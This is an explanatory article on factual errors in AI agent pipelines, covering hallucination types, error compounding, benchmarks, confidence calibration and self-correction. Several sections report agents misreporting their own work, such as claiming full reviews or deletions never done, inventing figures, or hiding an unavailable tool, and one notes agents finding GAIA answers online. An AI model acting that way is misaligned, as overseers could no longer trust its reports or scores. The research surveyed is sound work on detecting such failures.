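# Catching factual errors in AI agent pipelines: self-reflection, verification, human review and accuracy thresholds

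## What is a hallucination in an agent pipeline, and how does it spread?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps and can use tools such as search engines, databases and code. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false, unsupported by its sources, or wrong about what the agent did or saw. In a chat, a hallucination may be one wrong sentence in one answer, but an agent can base its next step on such a sentence.

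The computer scientist Mary Shaw has objected that the word "hallucination" anthropomorphises software and makes ordinary errors look like quirks. Models produce these errors partly because their training and the usual grading of their answers favour a guess over "I don't know".

### Agents, steps and checks

Suppose an investment firm asks an agent for a short report on a manufacturer, based on its annual filings. The agent writes a plan, searches a database of filings, opens several documents, copies figures, calculates growth rates and drafts the text. Researchers commonly split each step into a thought (the model's reasoning), an action (such as a search) and an observation (what the tool returns). The recorded sequence of steps is called the trajectory. The pipeline is the full set of model calls, tools, checks and people that the task passes through.

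Now suppose the company's revenue rose from $400 million to $480 million, but for the latest year the agent copies down $440 million, the revenue of the largest division. It calculates growth of 10 percent instead of 20. It then finds that competitors grew by 15 percent and concludes that the company is growing more slowly than they are. The calculation and the comparison are both correct given their inputs, but the wrong figure has reversed the conclusion.

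There are three ways to check an agent's work. The model can review its own work, which engineers call a reflection loop. In this example, it would reread a draft whose numbers all agree with one another. An outside verifier can also judge the output. For instance, a program might look up each revenue figure in the filing, where it would find $480 million. Or a person can review the report at a human checkpoint before the firm relies on it. How much that person catches will depend a good deal on whether they open the filing or only read the draft.

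### Three kinds of hallucination

Some hallucinations are false statements about the world. For example, an agent might write, without looking it up, that a manufacturer was founded in 1962 when it was founded in 1971. Anyone can find this error by checking a reliable reference work.

Other hallucinations are statements that their source does not support. For example, an agent might blame a fall in profits on a strike and cite the annual filing, which doesn't mention one. The strike may still have happened, and an agent can also accurately copy a figure that the company itself got wrong. So a checker has to read the cited passage and can't rely on general knowledge of the subject alone. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a similar real case, in which an agent could not find a figure for Scope 3 emissions (the indirect emissions of a company's suppliers and customers), so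 it picked a specific number and gave a plausible explanation for it. In other runs, agents opened a different file without saying so and presented its numbers as if they came from the official document.

Finally, an agent can misreport its own actions or what its tools returned. For example, it might write that it reviewed the filings of all nine subsidiaries when it opened only six. A checker needs the agent's trajectory to catch this, because reference works and the filings themselves don't show what the agent did. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was assigned to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

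Papers differ on whether an agent's false report of its own work counts as a hallucination. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) calls such reports overclaims and distinguishes them from hallucinations, because an overclaim is checked against the agent's own tool records and a hallucination against the input or world knowledge. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which deals with industrial workflows, uses the term "procedural" hallucination for an agent's claim to have completed a step that is absent from the trace. The broader definition suits pipelines, since a false "I checked this" can mislead the next step as badly as a false figure.

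Smyth and colleagues also measured the behaviour in a setting much like the filings example. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as vetting a set of mathematical proofs or auditing a code repository, with files short enough for every model to take in whole. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

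Many false work reports exaggerate real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3 percent of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the result to a branch that the requested change did not use. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a collection of user reports of agent failures, 10.3 percent of the reports concerned agents that misstated their own actions. Because the collection covers only failures, that figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

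### The arithmetic of compounding

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model of how errors add up over a long task, in which each step succeeds independently with probability p and any single error ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95 percent accuracy per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). Raising that to 95 percent requires a per-step accuracy of about 99.7 percent (0.95^(1/20)), or one error in about 390 steps instead of one in 20.

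| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Sinha and colleagues point out that this arithmetic, usually cited as bad news for agents, also means that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. An agent with accuracy p per step can complete roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. For a 50 percent chance of success, that is about 14 steps at 95 percent accuracy and 69 at 99 percent. The four-point improvement, which would look modest on a test of single questions, makes the feasible task about five times as long.

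### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that no error is harmless or repaired, but neither assumption holds for real agents.

How often an agent completes a whole task correctly depends on whether its errors are independent, as well as on its accuracy per step. If 95 percent of runs are perfect and the other 5 percent are wrong at every step, accuracy per step and success on the whole task are both 95 percent. If every 20-step run contains exactly one error, accuracy per step is still 95 percent, but no run is free of error. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show formally that even if confidence scores for single steps are accurate, multiplying them may not give an accurate score for the run, and that the size of the discrepancy depends on how strongly the errors correlate.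 They expect correlation because each step builds on the agent's own earlier outputs, and they found that step errors were coupled in real agent traces.

Errors in consecutive steps can be strongly linked. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. With a ratio of 12 and an average error rate of 5 percent, about 51 percent of 20-step runs would be free of error, compared with 36 percent if errors were independent, because the same number of errors would be concentrated in fewer runs.

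Some errors do not lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment on questions that a model had already answered correctly. The experimenters corrupted one step of the model's written reasoning, removed everything after it, and had the model continue. The model reached the right answer without addressing the error in 45 percent of cases, corrected the error in 27 percent, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28 percent. A language model judged these outcomes. A simpler rule-based count found that the error carried through in 43 percent of cases, so the exact split is uncertain.

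Agents also repair some of their mistakes, but not most. Rahman and colleagues found that 30.5 percent of runs with a mistake still solved the task. If that rate held in the 20-step example, the share of successful runs would rise from 36 to about 55 percent. In 38.5 percent of runs, the agent never detected its mistake. Software agents often overlooked their errors but recovered anyway because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem, whereas computer-use agents tended to notice an error and stay stuck. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from only about 19 percent of its erroneous steps on two tests of tool use.

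### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

The clustering that Rahman and colleagues measured may occur because one wrong step causes the next, or because some tasks are hard from start to finish. To separate these explanations, researchers must change the agent's history while keeping the task the same, as Sinha and colleagues did.

The researchers deliberately chose a simple task that needed no outside knowledge or planning. The model received a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically count against later turns.

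Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. If accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, 86 percent of runs would still have been error-free at that point, so accuracy per turn was falling as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's record of its own earlier answers, inserting errors at a chosen rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level because the text was long. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. Length affected larger models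 less. With a clean history, those above 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, where they write out long reasoning before they answer, stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may fully explain the stability. Thinking also let models do more in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80 percent accuracy, which implies about 99.99 percent accuracy per addition under the independence formula.

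Models that think before answering can still be misled by wrong solutions in their context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to verify each one, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percent. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong solution lowered the accuracy of the small model GPT-OSS-20B from 52 to 19 percent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88 to 82 percent on the same set and did not fall on another. Labelling the wrong solution as wrong did not remove the effect. On an arithmetic puzzle, the new answers were closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers written from scratch were.

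The two results are compatible if the effect of an earlier error depends on whether the model has to engage with it. In an addition task, a model can ignore all its past answers except the last total. An agent writing a report has to build on its earlier findings, so its situation is closer to the one Cheng and colleagues tested. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs on three more realistic agent tests and judged that roughly 20, 33 and 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they note that judging whether a step is correct is subjective in those tests.

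The compounding formula tends to be too optimistic when the per-step accuracy comes from short tests, because accuracy can fall once errors enter the record. Using an average over long runs in which errors cluster makes the formula too pessimistic.

### Why a late check struggles to find an early error

Errors tend to enter a run long before they become visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered about 18 percent of the way through, and the typical gap before a visible symptom was two thirds of the run. In 68 of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but an agent acted on it in only seven of those. When agents responded to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Wang and colleagues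 had no second set of human annotations to check these labels against, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found a similar pattern in 1,794 manually annotated runs of coding agents. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until recovery was no longer possible.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find the step where a hallucination began. Of its 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, 443 ended in a hallucinated answer. Human annotators marked the responsible step, the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right. Liu and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into five categories and asked 13 language models to name the responsible step. For each category, the table gives an example from the filings report and the share of responsible steps that the models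 found.

| Category | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of five proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The plan assumes the wrong financial year | 25.4% | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | The agent misreads a division's revenue as the total | 45.1% | 34.6% |
| Reasoning | The agent miscalculates a growth rate | 64.4% | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | The agent accepts a false figure from the user | 50.7% | 47.9% |
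| Tool use | The agent passes the wrong company code to the database | 14.6% | 11.6% |
| All | | 41.1% | 35.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall, scoring 41.1 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for random guessing. The paper's abstract sets a figure of 11.6 percent for tool use beside Gemini's result, but that figure is the average of the five proprietary models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best score in that category, at 19.4 percent. The test is harder than everyday work because Liu and colleagues discarded every trajectory on which four AI judges agreed. Human annotators also found it difficult, initially agreeing on the responsible step in 77.9 percent of cases.

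Newer models still struggle to find the first mistake in a run. Rahman and colleagues tested six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on much longer runs, averaging about 30 steps. The best model found the first mistake in 26.8 percent of software runs and 32.3 percent of computer-use runs. A far smaller model that the researchers had trained specifically for this task did better, so training can improve this skill.

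One reason for the difficulty is that an error is most visible in the conclusion, which is rarely where it began. In one AgentHallu case, an agent had to name the publisher of a paper. It guessed "Elsevier" while planning, before any search, and the guess then steered its searches. The judging model identified step 4, where the agent stated its answer, as the source of the error, though the guess had entered at step 1. The steps in between are often correct given what came before, so they give few clues to where the error began. In the filings report, a judge working back from the conclusion finds a correct growth calculation and a sound comparison before reaching the error, the copied $440 million. A judge who sees only the finished report can't inspect the faulty step at all. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) criticizes the usual tests of research agents for grading the final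 report without counting hallucinations along the way.

Tool errors add another difficulty because they can look normal as text. For example, a judge can recognise that a database query uses the wrong company code only if it tracks what the database contains and what the agent was trying to get from it.

Hallucinations are harder to trace in longer trajectories. GPT-5 identified the responsible step in 40.3 percent of AgentHallu trajectories with up to five steps, but in 23.9 percent of those with eleven or more. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that long trajectories reduce models' ability to locate the first error more than their ability to judge individual steps.

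One remedy is to check each step as it happens, before later steps can obscure an error. Liu and colleagues tried this by showing the judge the trajectory one step at a time and stopping at the first hallucination it flagged. GPT-5's accuracy at identifying the responsible step rose from 32.7 to 42.7 percent, but it had to process more than three times as much text. It got no better at detecting whether a trajectory contained a hallucination at all, which seems to be easier when the whole run is visible.

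## How often do current models and agents get facts wrong?

A model's error rate depends on what testers count. Suppose the agent from the filings example writes ten reports with 30 figures each, and three of the reports contain one wrong figure each. Then 1 percent of its figures are wrong, but 30 percent of its reports contain an error. If the firm also asked for two more reports, which the agent declined to write because it couldn't find the filings, then 30 percent of the reports it wrote contain an error, but only 25 percent of the reports the firm requested do.

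OpenAI has published error rates per claim and per response. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025, the news site Aigazine gives OpenAI's figures as 0.8 percent of claims wrong and 5.8 percent of responses with at least one major error. The two rates would differ by about this much if each response made seven claims and errors were independent. An older OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows nearly equal rates for GPT-5 Thinking, at 4.5 percent of claims and 4.8 percent of responses. In the later comparison with GPT-5.2, the figures for GPT-5 Thinking are 1.1 and 7.3 percent. The prompts, the grading or the version of the model must have changed between the two, so readers can't measure progress by comparing rates from different reports.

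### One set of answers, several error rates

Even a single test can yield very different rates. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent testing company asks models factual questions about business, health, law, software and other fields. A model can answer or say that it doesn't know. Its net score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, with no penalty for declining. Its hallucination rate is

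wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Correct answers do not appear in that formula. The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the highest accuracy (79 percent) and net score (67). The difference between these figures implies that about 12 answers in 100 were wrong and 9 were partial or missing. Wrong answers therefore make up about 57 percent of the 21 that were not correct, which is the hallucination rate. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the rate is between about 51 and 63 percent. The table compares this model with a hypothetical cautious one that answers 60 percent of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4 percent. The table counts every answer that is neither right nor wrong as declined.

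| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hypothetical cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, per 100 questions | 79 | 60 |
| Wrong, per 100 questions | 12 | 1.6 |
| Declined, per 100 questions | 9 | 38.4 |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 13% | 2.6% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Net score | 67 | 58 |

Fable's 57 percent hallucination rate means that when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it declined, not that most of its answers were false. The rate measures a tendency to guess, so it can rise even as a model makes fewer errors. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 40 percent, which is lower than Fable's even though the model is wrong more often. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had a similar profile. It ranked first on accuracy and net score but 15th on avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

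Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent each. Neither is among the top three on net score, where third place is 64. A model with a 4 percent hallucination rate would score above 64 if it answered more than about 66 percent of questions correctly, so their accuracy must be no higher than that, which is well below Fable's. A low hallucination rate evidently does not require wide knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and the next lowest rate after the two Gemini models, 8 percent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

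Which profile is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and on that measure Fable scores higher than the cautious model in the table. If the score subtracted twice as much for a wrong answer, the cautious model would score higher.

Neither profile shows how often a model errs in everyday use. When Artificial Analysis made version 1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed. The test also measures recall, while many agents can search for an answer. Memorisation of published questions seems to be a minor problem, since the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

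### Agents at legal work

An agent's errors usually end up inside a longer piece of work, where a reader may miss them. The legal AI company Harvey has built a benchmark of such work, and Artificial Analysis runs a version with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. In one public example, the agent reads the contracts in a company acquisition, looks for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and writes a report for the deal team. Three language models then grade the report against a list of criteria.

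Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check of every document against the task's source files. Work that contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, gets no credit even if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis added this rule because Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly affected which outputs lawyers preferred. The table gives results for five of the leading models, all at their highest effort setting.

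| Model | Developer | Tasks passed | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | OpenAI | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Astra for Law had the best score, only 20.8 percent, but it produced a material hallucination about once in 33 tasks. It lost most of its credit because a task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion, so small omissions compound, much as errors do over a long run. Hallucinations hurt Muse Spark 1.3 far more. It met a larger share of the criteria than any other model in the top 15 and would have ranked first on the criteria alone, but its documents contained between one and two material hallucinations on average.

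The legal results also differ sharply from those on factual recall. Claude Fable 5.2 recalls the most facts on AA-Omniscience, yet on legal work it produced about 12 times as many material hallucinations per task as GPT-6.2 Astra. Recalling facts and staying faithful to documents appear to be separate abilities, although Fable's tendency to guess could contribute to both results. Artificial Analysis reported at launch that Claude Fable 5 led the first version of the legal benchmark, which had no hallucination check, with 14.2 percent. The tasks and judges have also changed since then, so the hallucination check can't account for the whole difference.

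### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish a system card, a report on testing and safety, with most major models. Recent cards give more information about improvement than about how often errors occur. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially when the models were set to reason very little.

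OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, because the sample consists of conversations already flagged for errors. The comparison between models may also be skewed. If some of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the sample includes that model's known failures but none of Astra's.

OpenAI also tested for false claims about completed work. On coding tasks selected to elicit dishonest behaviour, it counted misleading statements in the final message, such as false reports that the model had run a check or taken an action. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as Astra. In another test, the task called for a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention this. On slightly updated versions of the tests, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Sol was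 nearly eightfold on the first and nearly sixteenfold on the second. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent such behaviour, so the underlying rates don't describe those products either.

Anthropic has reported a large drop as well. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of the system card from June, puts the share of dishonest code summaries at 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. By comparison, the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested falsely claimed a complete review in about 36 percent of all runs. The tests prompt dishonesty in different ways, which probably affects the rate as much as the choice of model does.

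The scores in OpenAI's launch post for Astra are the best at any effort setting (Fortune, 2026), so a customer who runs the model at one fixed setting may see worse results. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also pointed out that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI performed its evaluations.

### Running the same task five times

Most of these figures are averages, which hide whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure that difference and several others. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks:

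- GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. People typically answer more than 90 percent of them correctly.
- τ-bench puts the agent in the role of an airline's customer service, where it talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors.

Researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measures. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

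The researchers ran every task five times to measure consistency, which an average success rate doesn't capture. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80 percent of attempts. The first solves the same eight tasks out of ten every time and always fails the other two, while the second has an 80 percent chance of success on every attempt at any task. The measure pass^k is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all k attempts. With k = 5, the first agent scores 80 percent and the second 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

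Many benchmarks instead use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. With five attempts, this reverses the ranking, giving the first agent 80 percent and the second 99.97 percent. Pass@k is the relevant figure if a program can recognise the right answer among the five. But a customer who asks for a refund gets only one attempt, and an airline could learn which two kinds of request not to send to the first agent.

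Rabanser and colleagues found a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k in all the models. They also calculated an outcome consistency score for each task, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, the score makes sense only alongside accuracy.

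Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes outcome consistency as low across all models, with scores from 0.55 to 0.87 in its overall table. An agent would score 0.87 if its runs split four to one on about one task in five and agreed on all the others. Earlier versions of these scores were worse because the formula mistakenly gave zero to any task without a unanimous result. The researchers corrected it after four readers noticed the problem. They also closed three routes by which agents could get the answers to the GAIA benchmark, including looking up copies of it online.

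Agents also varied in how they worked. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and their use of computing resources fluctuated. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models have more ways to solve a problem.

Most models performed almost as well as before when the researchers made a fifth of the calls to tools and interfaces fail at first, or renamed fields and changed date formats. Accuracy fell more when they reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations but kept the meaning. According to the tracker, agents then lost between 4 and 24 percent of their accuracy. The losses were larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to run an entirely different search.

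The paper's main claim is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. In the tracker's table, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrow partly because a third of the score is robustness, on which even weak models do well, so there was little room for improvement. The individual measures are more mixed, and the two that concern confidence moved in different directions.

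### Knowing the average but not the failures

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. Rabanser and colleagues judged these ratings on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the tasks it rates at 80 are correct. Discrimination is how well the ratings rank right outputs above wrong ones. The researchers measured it as the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher rating. A score of 1 means the success always had the higher rating, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

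An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without separating its successes from its failures. If it succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and reports 70 percent confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't show which tasks went wrong. Another agent might rate its successes at 99 percent and its failures at 95. It is badly overconfident, but its ratings separate the two perfectly, so a firm could still use them to choose which outputs a person should check.

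Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. In the tracker it ranges from 0.36 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Discrimination ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75. The agent with the highest accuracy in the table, 80 percent, scored 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying which of its answers were wrong.

On GAIA, discrimination has not improved noticeably and has worsened in some of the newest models, though most models could still raise their accuracy somewhat by setting aside the answers they were least sure of. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved, but from such a low level that setting aside uncertain answers still didn't help most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained even modestly from it. All the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench.

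These results apply to one way of measuring confidence, asking the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues chose it because ordinary customers of the leading models cannot see the internal probabilities that other methods use, and because a separate judge model adds cost and delay.

### Wrong refunds

In customer service, a factual error can take effect immediately. GPT-4o, a language model, checked the τ-bench runs for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check or changing a booking without permission. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

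Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would still have an excellent average. They also argue that the reliability standard should depend on how an agent is used. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system.

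### How far the findings reach

The study covers two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and its 26 airline tasks are a small sample. The safety results rely on a language model's judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective. Where they could, they set the models to always pick the most likely next word, which removes a major source of variation, so agents in normal use may be less consistent.

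The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, date from April and May 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 have since succeeded them, so the study can't show whether the slow progress in consistency and discrimination has continued.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately from accuracy as models improve. They accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they note that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. They add that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

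Measuring consistency separately adds little once accuracy is high, even if it is still short of 100 percent. If attempts at the same task are independent, an agent with 80 percent accuracy can have a pass^5 (the chance that it gets a task right on all five attempts) anywhere between 33 and 80 percent, so a tester learns a lot by measuring it. At 99 percent accuracy, pass^5 must lie between 95 and 99 percent. No accuracy below 100 percent guarantees discrimination, which means being less confident in wrong answers than in right ones. An agent that is right 99 times in 100 may still be just as confident the one time it is wrong.

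## Can a model correct its own answer by rereading it?

In a reflection loop, the agent from the filings example would reread its finished report, list any problems it noticed and write a new version, perhaps more than once. It would get no new evidence. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, to distinguish it from revision that draws on a search result, a failed test or a person's comments.

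Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described the best-known version of the loop. The same model does all the work, under different instructions:

1. The model receives the task and writes an answer.
2. It rereads the task and the answer and writes a critique, which should point to a specific fault and propose a concrete change.
3. If the critique finds nothing to improve, or the loop has reached its limit (four rounds in these experiments), the latest answer is final.
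4. Otherwise the model writes a new answer, with its earlier answers and critiques in view, and then criticises that one.

The stop rule relies on the model's assessment of its own answer, so the model can approve a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one. In the filings report, the incorrect $440 million figure would probably remain because nothing else in the draft contradicts it.

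### Where the early gains came from

Madaan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 critique and revise their own answers on seven tasks, and scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The gains were large on tasks judged by preference, such as writing an engaging reply, and where the model had to fit up to 30 given concepts into its text and could easily miss some. On school maths problems, the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's critique of its maths was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. When an outside source flagged wrong answers, the gain on maths rose to more than 5 points.

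*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to agents that attempt a task several times. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short lesson about what went wrong and keeps it in memory for the next attempt. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, and GPT-4's score on a coding test rose from 80 to 91 percent.

These agents had evidence beyond their own opinion. In the simulator they saw the result of each action, and on coding tasks they could run their own tests. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it had failed. The agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

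Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much the benefit of self-correction depended on knowing when the answer was correct. They compared stopping the self-correction loop as soon as the answer was correct with letting the model decide when to stop. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on 200 questions from each test, except HotpotQA, where they used 100.

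| Test | First answer | Revised, loop stops at the right answer | One revision, model decides | Two revisions, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| HotpotQA, from memory | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

HotpotQA comes closest to testing for the factual errors in an agent's report, because the model had to recall facts. The model's accuracy fell by six points after two rounds of rereading. On the common-sense questions, one revision halved the weaker GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76 to 38 percent. The wrong options on that test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to reconsider made it more likely to choose them.

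They also found two flaws in how researchers had measured the gains. In one Self-Refine task, the first prompt explained the requirements less fully than the critique prompt. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 percent on its first attempt, and critique and revision lowered that to 75.1. The other flaw was not accounting for the number of model calls. One round of critique and revision takes three calls, which could instead produce three independent answers for a majority vote. On school maths, such a vote raised the accuracy of a GPT-3.5 model from 76.7 to 82.5 percent.

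### How recovery and harm add up

Two rates determine what a round of revision does to accuracy. The recovery rate, r, is the share of initially wrong answers that the revision makes right. The harm rate, h, is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If a is the initial accuracy, revision gains (1 − a) × r and loses a × h, so

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h.

Suppose a model fixes 30 percent of its wrong answers and spoils 2 percent of its right ones. If it starts with 70 right answers out of 100, it fixes 9 of the 30 wrong ones and spoils 1.4 of the right ones, for a gain of 7.6 points. If it starts with 95 right answers, it fixes 1.5 and spoils 1.9, for a loss of 0.4 points. The two rates are the same in both cases, but in the second the model has too few wrong answers for its fixes to make up for the right answers it spoils.

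Revision pays only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a), the ratio of right to wrong answers at the start.

| Initial accuracy | Change with r = 30% and h = 2% | Revision pays if r exceeds h by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +14.0 points | 1 |
| 70% | +7.6 points | 2.3 |
| 90% | +1.2 points | 9 |
| 95% | −0.4 points | 19 |
| 99% | −1.7 points | 99 |

GPT-4's result on school maths fits this pattern. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent in one round, so it must have changed at least 4.2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. To offset even that many new errors, it would have had to correct almost nine in ten of its original ones.

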